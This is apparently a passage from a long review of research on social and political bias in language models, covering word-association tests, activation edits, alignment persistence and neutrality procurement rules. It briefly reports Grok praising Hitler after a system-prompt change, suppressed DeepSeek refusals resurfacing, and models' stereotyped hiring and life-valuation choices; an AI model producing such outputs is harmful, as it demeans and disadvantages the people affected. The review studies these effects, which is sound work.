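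A more basic objection is that a colour association may not be a social one. English speakers talk of black moods and blacklists, and a revolver may be black. A model that pairs "black" with "agony" could be following these uses without linking either word to people. When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70-billion-parameter model gave the negative word to the Black name 38.5 percent of the time, a slight bias in the opposite direction.

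Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever its origin. That standard is defensible for text that people will see, but associations that meet it don't establish that alignment made the model more prejudiced against Black people, and the result with names is evidence against that. Some of Bai and colleagues' results are open to the same doubt, because their highest racial scores came from tests with the word "black" and the scores for African and Arab names were lower. The doubt doesn't apply to the dialect study, which used no colour words, or to tests that pair "Ben" and "Julia" with careers and family.

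### A 2026 audit that contradicts its own summary

Most of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4.1, on nine kinds of bias and seven kinds of task. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products. Their abstract reports that models counter stereotypes on explicit tests but reproduce them on implicit ones.

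Their figures for explicit decisions show the opposite. When a prompt asked which of two people should get a position or a resource, the models refused 16.1 percent of the time. When they answered, they chose the stereotyped option 98 percent of the time. They chose it less often, 81.5 percent of the time, in the implicit task of completing a sentence. GPT-5.4-mini followed the stereotype in every decision it made but in only 57.4 percent of its sentence completions. The abstract's pattern appears in one result, for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the stereotyped answer only 15.6 percent of the time when asked which of two scenarios was more plausible.

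A perfect score for stereotyping is so unlike other results for recent models that the scoring needs checking. The audit also included no base models, so its results can't separate the effect of alignment training from other differences between companies. Kumar and colleagues treat Grok as the less aligned case, but they infer this from its behaviour.

Their comparison of refusals is more useful, because it changes only the direction of the association. For caste, models refused 8.7 percent of the prompts with a negative description, such as "polluted", and 1.0 percent of those with a positive one, such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6 and 3.4 percent. Refusals were therefore rare even for negative descriptions. And if a model refuses to describe a low caste as polluted but describes Brahmins as pure, its output still conveys much the same ranking.

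Kumar and colleagues also suggest that developers neglect biases with few benchmarks. Caste, which has one benchmark, had an average stereotype score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for race, which has seven. The pattern isn't consistent, since gender has eight benchmarks and scored about the same as geography, which has one.

### Letting the model reason, or telling it to be fair

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) take the most pessimistic view. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, they argue that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives its decisions, and that bias is growing with each generation of models. Lehr owns equity in a firm that works on debiasing. Some of the studies behind the claim that bias is growing found more bias in larger models, but newer models differ from older ones in more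 than size.

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested whether this changes scores on Bai and colleagues' word test. They ran the test 50 times for each of the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
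|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result for Claude is the clearest, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT they had to compare two different models, and for Llama they could only add an instruction to think step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a reasoning switch, but using it made no significant difference, so reasoning alone isn't enough to produce the effect.

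Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social content. "Cause" usually appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones, although people rate both words as neutral. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model. Reasoning therefore seems to leave the learned links between words in place while letting some models apply what they learned about stereotypes in alignment training. The differences between topics fit this account. Reasoning helped most with race and guilt, an obvious stereotype, and least with skin tone, where "dark" and "light" have many other meanings.

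If alignment training leaves a stereotyped association in the model but keeps it out of the answers, the stereotype could be called hidden. People suppress first impressions in the same way, though, and a user who gets a fair answer has little reason to care how the model computed it. The association becomes a problem when the model fails to detect that a situation calls for suppressing it.

Telling a model to avoid stereotypes can have a similar effect. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that models with at least 22 billion parameters and training from human feedback gave less biased answers when the prompt asked them to. A company could add such an instruction at no cost, but it is less dependable in realistic work.

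### Whether word associations predict decisions

Few people would mind a model writing "girl" after "literature" if it treated girls and boys alike in everything that mattered, so Bai and colleagues also tested models' decisions. For example, they asked GPT-4 to invent profiles of a married couple called Julia and Ben, then say who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop.

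A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If a model with a score of 0 chose evenly, one with a score of 1 would discriminate about 73 percent of the time. This relationship is strong, but the study's design made it more likely to appear. GPT-4 did both tasks within a single prompt, so its word pairs were in its context when it made the decision. The decisions also mirrored the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

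The measured bias also depends on the form of the question. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers described one person at a time and asked for a yes or no. It said yes to female students studying science 91 percent of the time and to their studying humanities 100 percent of the time. Forcing a choice between two people turns a slight preference into a consistent result. Ranking applicants for one job forces the same kind of choice, so the comparative test isn't artificial, but its results don't carry over to a system that assesses each applicant alone.

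More realistic hiring tests raise doubts about the implicit measures. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had commercial and open models decide which job candidates to interview. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but stopped working when the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

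A developer who relied on a word-association test would have expected the opposite result. Both results can be correct, because Bai and colleagues tested different models. Alignment training may also have overcorrected in hiring, as Google's tuning did with Gemini's images. Either way, a company that checked only for prejudice against Black applicants would have missed that the system was unfair.

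Some biases have no source in the training text. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that make real decisions. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, models in its selection tasks became biased about groups they had never encountered, although the researchers had controlled the candidates' actual quality. Suppose a model tries one person from an invented group in a job and the person does well. If it keeps choosing from that group, it never learns that the others are just as good. Because this bias forms as the model makes decisions, cleaner training data can't prevent it and tests for existing stereotypes can't detect it.

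Having a person make the final decision is only a partial safeguard. In hiring experiments that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite, people working with a moderately biased model mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. People resisted only when the model's bias was extreme.

### Editing the model's internals

Karvonen and Marks also tried a correction inside the network, closely resembling what Bolukbasi and colleagues did to word vectors. They used simple artificial examples to find the directions in the model's activations that vary with race and gender, then neutralised those directions each time the model ran. The difference in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, including in the realistic settings where written instructions had failed.

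If Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies here, traces of race and gender should survive in the other activations. Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer a candidate's group from clues such as their college. In hiring, however, the test is whether equally qualified candidates get interviews at the same rate, which an employer can measure directly. The makers of word vectors had no such test because they couldn't know what other people would build with them.

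This edit makes a model less sensitive to race, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a model more sensitive to it. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A hiring model can compare qualifications without information about an applicant's race, but a model that answers open questions has to recognise when a question concerns race before it can apply what it has learned about fairness. An edit that suits hiring could therefore make a model worse at answering open questions.

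Pruning, another type of edit, carries over less well to new settings. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) pruned language models by switching off the neurons or larger components that contribute most to racially biased answers. Pruning individual neurons reduced bias without making the models behave much more strangely, but the benefit shrank quickly outside the setting used to choose what to prune. For instance, pruning based on financial decisions did little to reduce bias in commercial transactions. Ma and colleagues infer that a model stores racial bias only partly as a general idea and partly as many separate patterns tied to particular situations. They would therefore place legal responsibility on the companies that use a model for a specific purpose, since the developer of a general model can't correct in advance for settings it hasn't tested.

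## When there is no agreed unbiased answer: values in general systems

An employer can check whether a hiring model treats equally qualified people alike, but nobody has an equivalent check for a chatbot asked whether abortion should be legal.

### From correct transcripts to contested advice

A transcript is correct if it matches what the speaker said, whatever the values of the company that trained the speech recogniser. General systems also give advice, rank options and judge people's work, where the right answer depends partly on values. For example, whether to move an ageing parent into a care home depends on health and cost, but also on what children owe their parents, which families disagree about.

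The training signal for such answers comes mainly from the workers who compare a model's replies and the company that writes their instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits that the company rewards in training. One is that the model's role is to inform people, not to challenge their existing beliefs. Many users would want that from an assistant, but a teacher might think a good adviser sometimes has to challenge people. A company that rewarded the opposite trait would be teaching the model a different value, so retraining a model on such questions replaces one set of values with another.

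A more capable model fits its training target more closely. This helps when the target is an accurate transcript, but not when people disagree about the right answer. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer replies that favour one side of a dispute, and the model is trained only to raise the raters' approval. It would score highest by favouring that side every time, since any mixture of replies would win fewer comparisons. A weaker model that sometimes misjudged the raters would give more varied answers. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this effect.

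In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson gives the broadest philosophical version of the argument. Johnson sets aside the social patterns in training data and the fact that engineers work for firms that want profits, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to such pressures, could build an algorithm free of values.

Johnson thinks prediction cannot be value-free, because evidence alone never settles what to predict. Any finite set of records is consistent with indefinitely many conclusions about new cases. A program trained on the records of a thousand defendants still needs some assumption about which similarities between them and the next defendant matter. Defenders of value-free science accept this but allow only assumptions that help us reach the truth, such as a preference for simple theories. Johnson, drawing on feminist philosophy of science, replies that nobody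 can cleanly separate such assumptions from social and political values.

Values also enter through the risk of error, because how much evidence should be enough to label a defendant high-risk depends on how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Johnson reads debates about fairness in criminal risk scores, such as COMPAS, as instances of this old problem. A defender of value-free algorithms could fall back on a narrower ideal, in which algorithms only update probabilities and people make every decision. Johnson grants that this ideal might be defensible, but says it would leave machine learning with very little use.

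If Johnson is right, the argument also covers speech recognition, since somebody decided that a recogniser should write "test" when a speaker says "tes". Yet people agree about nearly all transcripts, so the argument shows that values are unavoidable, but not that people disagree about them. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" and asks how to distinguish legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones. It proposes that the way to tell them apart should depend on the context.

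People often confuse two claims about removing bias from general systems. The first is that a model's leanings are hard to change once training has instilled them. The second is that a developer who could change them at will would still have no neutral position to choose. Evidence that retuning is easy counts against the first claim but not the second.

### How firmly training fixes a leaning

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives some of the best evidence that leanings persist. Ji and colleagues trained a base model on example answers and saved copies of it along the way. They then trained an earlier copy to behave like a later one, and a later copy to behave like an earlier one. Training the later copy to behave like the earlier one produced a lower training loss with every model and dataset they tested, which they take to mean it was easier.

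They also report a "rebound", in which models trained on more examples of good behaviour behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection (2026)* restates their explanation, which treats training as data compression. In this account, the text a model learns from before alignment is vastly larger than the alignment data, so it influences the model's behaviour much more.

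These experiments compared behaviour such as safe and unsafe answers, and political opinions may not respond in the same way. A low loss can also mean only that the text was easy to predict, and the earlier copies may have written plainer answers. A model doesn't rebound on its own, because its parameters stay the same until someone trains it again. The risk is greatest for a company that fine-tunes a model it bought without checking what else has changed.

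The stage of training may also matter. In 2025, Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama and Qwen models through alignment training. They found that fine-tuning on example answers largely set the values the models expressed, and that the later stage, which rewards preferred answers, rarely changed them much.

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the government's position on them. A month later, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer such questions. Rager and colleagues found that year that the retrained model generally answered these questions, but that some of the old refusals returned in a compressed copy, which showed that the retraining had suppressed part of the behaviour without removing it.

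Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1, advertised the result as unbiased, and named it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. It could train the model towards a factual answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square. But whether Taiwan ought to be independent is a question of values, and retraining can only replace one government's view with someone else's.

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. The new prompt instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts, and xAI withdrew the instruction. The episode suggests that developers can shift a model's politics quickly and substantially with one sentence and no retraining, but can't easily predict the result.

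Smaller changes, such as adjusting the prompt, can also work. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral responses, which more users trusted. Anthropic also found that system prompts could appreciably affect how even-handed models were.

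So the technical claim is mostly wrong about the answers users see, which developers can change within hours. It is more accurate about what remains inside the model, such as stereotypes that alignment training keeps out of most replies but does not remove.

### How a model values lives in different countries

Some leanings seem to have no author. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used models' choices between outcomes to estimate how much they valued various things, including lives in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve:

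U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve relating the number of lives to the value that the model's choices imply. From these curves they calculated exchange rates, or how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o's choices implied a significantly lower value for lives in the United States than for lives in China, and a lower value for lives in China than for lives in Pakistan. OpenAI probably did not want this ranking. Mazeika and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "deeply ingrained biases".

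The ranking is more informative than the size of the exchange rates, which depends heavily on how the model responds to numbers. Suppose a is the same for two countries, and b is 0.5 higher for the second. Setting the two curves equal gives

lives in the first country equal to one in the second = e^(0.5 / a)

With the same difference in b, the answer is 2.7 lives if a is 0.5 and 148 if a is 0.1. A model that barely responds to the number of people at stake will therefore seem to value some lives over a hundred times as much as others, even if its preference between the countries is slight.

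Asking a model to choose between two outcomes can also turn a slight preference into a consistent one, as it did in Bai and colleagues' tests. The exchange rates don't show that GPT-4o would favour Pakistan if an aid agency asked it how to divide a budget.

This case concerns values, but it is easier in one respect than most political questions because the answer is less contested. Few people would defend GPT-4o's ranking, and most would accept that a life counts the same wherever it is. A developer could train towards an exchange rate of one between lives in different places and check the result.

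### A government definition of neutrality

The United States government has tried to make neutrality a condition of its AI contracts. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate about history and science and to admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

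Some of the order's complaints concern errors that almost everyone would recognise, such as an image generator changing the race of the Founding Fathers. Others are more open to dispute. For example, the order counts incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. Suppose an official asks a model to explain the result of Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. Many social scientists would mention unconscious bias as a possible reason, and a truthful summary of the research would have to include it, but another official could cite its inclusion as a breach of neutrality.

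DEI is also the only dogma the order names. An administration with different politics could write the same principle with different examples and be just as confident that its examples were neutral.

The order also contains a more modest standard, under which developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Under the order, the budget office must let companies comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. A company could meet this standard with a model that leaned heavily to one side if it disclosed the leaning.

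The guidance that followed in December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), relies mainly on disclosure. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, tells agencies to collect a model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training and known risks, user guides, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for more, including the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts. The guidance sets no minimum score for models, and it restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

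The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then had to turn this into contract terms. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *GSA's new AI clause*, the draft clause named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of prohibited dogmas but gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The government would test models with undisclosed benchmarks. Baker Botts warned that officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological content, although state laws increasingly require such tests.

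Software companies objected that the standards were too vague to follow. Their trade group, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

In the version of its AI acquisition policy that it issued in autumn 2026, the GSA mostly gave up on defining neutrality. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to produce models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

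Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants the government to evaluate models for bias but objected to the remaining phrase, because "ideological content could mean very different things to different people."

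The Pentagon has done the opposite. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's head of contracting policy sent out templates on 20 October 2026 for writing the two principles into contracts and noted that compliance is mandatory. Two parts of the government are therefore applying the same order with different contract language, and neither has said how an official would recognise a neutral answer. The officials haven't found a definition despite having over a year, two rounds of public comment and good reason to find one, though one politically charged attempt doesn't prove that it is impossible.

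### How companies score political bias

AI companies have had to be more specific, because an automated test needs a scoring rule. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative question. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, reads each answer and looks for five faults:

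- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

It then scores the answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. OpenAI's o3 model had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors.

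OpenAI had also written reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even those didn't score zero, the bottom of the scale, so it is hard to interpret zero as neutrality. One-sided coverage also counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone must first decide which views are legitimate. That is easy for immigration levels but harder for whether schools should teach creationism, where the dispute is partly about whether the dissenting view is legitimate.

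OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. The models may have a political leaning, or the liberal prompts may have been more extreme. One liberal prompt asks about "racist border militarization" while children die, and its conservative counterpart describes a country "being invaded". No instrument can check whether two such prompts are equally inflammatory.

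The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people don't ask about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1 percent of those political responses could be biased.

Anthropic tests for a narrower property it calls even-handedness. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting the Democrats' health care policy and one for an essay supporting the Republicans'. A Claude model compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the pair scores badly. Separate measures record how often the tested model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

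| Model, late 2025 | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The choice of grader seems to matter less. When GPT-5 graded the same replies, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. The two models could still make the same mistakes, though. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

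Much of what this test catches is uncontroversial, since few people of any party think a model should write a good essay for one side and a poor one for the other. The difference resembles an error gap between accents, with political groups instead, and developers can train it away. By October 2026 Anthropic was reporting a score of 99 percent for its Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That website, which runs on AI, tested two of the models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a judge model from another company rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. Even a score of 36 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 90 percent.

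But people can also reject equal treatment as a standard, since it can make the weaker case look stronger than it is. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, and someone has to choose between the two aims when they conflict. Pairs also cover only two sides, which suits American politics better than the politics of a country with several large parties. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures might give quite different results.

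### The same models on other tests

The *Washington Post* tested chatbots on sensitive political issues in June 2026. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports that ChatGPT leaned left 80 percent of the time and that Claude and Grok also leaned left to varying degrees. 商傳媒 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 percent of the time, both sides 47 percent of the time, and never the right-leaning view alone.

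This wouldn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's high scores even if the versions of Claude had been the same. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when someone asks an open question. Counting left-leaning answers has a weakness, though, because an accurate answer will count as a leaning on an issue where the facts support one party's position.

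In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), relaying the results from TechCrunch, reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent. Local opinion made only a limited difference, as GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

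OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The instruction also prevents models from setting out the candidates' positions and leaving the choice to the voter, which is the reply most companies would want. But it does show which way each model leans when it has to choose, and some voters will ask this way. Part of the difference may come from web search results, which retraining the model wouldn't change. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and posts from X, Musk's social network, in 41 percent.

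A Swedish study from the same month found much less partisanship. Researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, sorted them into positive, negative and neutral, and compared them with the parties' positions in that autumn's election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party. GPT's texts were notably neutral and balanced. Grok was the exception, with very different positions on migration, crime and gender.

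| Test | How it scores an answer | What it treats as neutral | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model looks for five faults | A reply that follows OpenAI's guidelines | o3 had the worst score, 0.138 out of 1 |
| Anthropic | A model compares replies to opposing requests | Equally good help for both sides | Grok 4 was 96% even-handed |
| *Washington Post*, in Wulfsohn | By the political side it favours | Giving both sides | ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time |
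| Convovo, in Bot Mutiny | By the party of the candidate named | No neutral answer allowed | Grok 4.7 chose Republicans 92% of the time |
| Chalmers University of Technology | Positive, negative or neutral on each issue | Favouring no Swedish party | Five of six models were near the centre |

These tests have variously found Grok even-handed, somewhat left-leaning and overwhelmingly Republican. Its versions changed over the year, so some of the variation may reflect real changes in the model. Within the same month, GPT was balanced in a Swedish test and almost entirely Democratic in an American one. The two tests used different tasks, but the political centre also differs between the countries, so a developer has to choose a country and a year before calling a model centrist. For example, answers that assumed tax-funded health care would be unremarkable in Sweden but well to the left in the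 United States.

### Procedures, choice and disclosure

One reply is that people who disagree about outcomes can still agree on a fair way of reaching them, as they do with elections. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained a model on the results. Rules chosen this way have a better claim to legitimacy than a company's private guidelines. They still aren't neutral, because whoever organises the vote decides who takes part, and users in other countries had no say in this one.

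Hall's research suggests a procedure that needs fewer resources: measure how slanted users think the answers are, and adjust the model until more users trust it. Hall thinks this could also give policymakers a way to begin evaluating bias. The procedure would reveal condescending or loaded language that a company's staff might not notice. But if most users believe something false, the true answer will look slanted to them, so a developer would have to keep questions of fact out of the procedure.

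Showing several views avoids picking a winner and is probably the best default for open questions about abortion or immigration. The model still has to choose how many views to include, which comes first, and which are too poorly supported to mention. Models also show several views less often than one might expect from their makers' statements. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46 percent of its replies, the highest rate of the six models tested. Leaving out opposing views isn't always a fault, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want them included.

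Companies can also leave the choice to users. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. This works well for private advice. A religious user and a secular one can get different guidance on raising children without affecting each other. It fails when a single answer applies to everyone, such as when a model moderates a forum or marks exam essays. No setting then satisfies people who want opposite answers, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' example. Many people will never change the default, so the company's choice of default still matters.

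The remaining proposal is to stop aiming for neutrality and have models disclose their leanings, as a newspaper might state its politics. The executive order already accepts disclosure by the developer. Asking the model is less reliable, because alignment training shapes what it says about its own politics as much as what it says about anyone else's. GPT-4's open praise for African Americans did not predict how it judged their dialect, and a model that describes itself as neutral could still recommend one party in nearly every race. Buyers would learn more from the company's training guidelines and several outside tests, including those the model did badly on.
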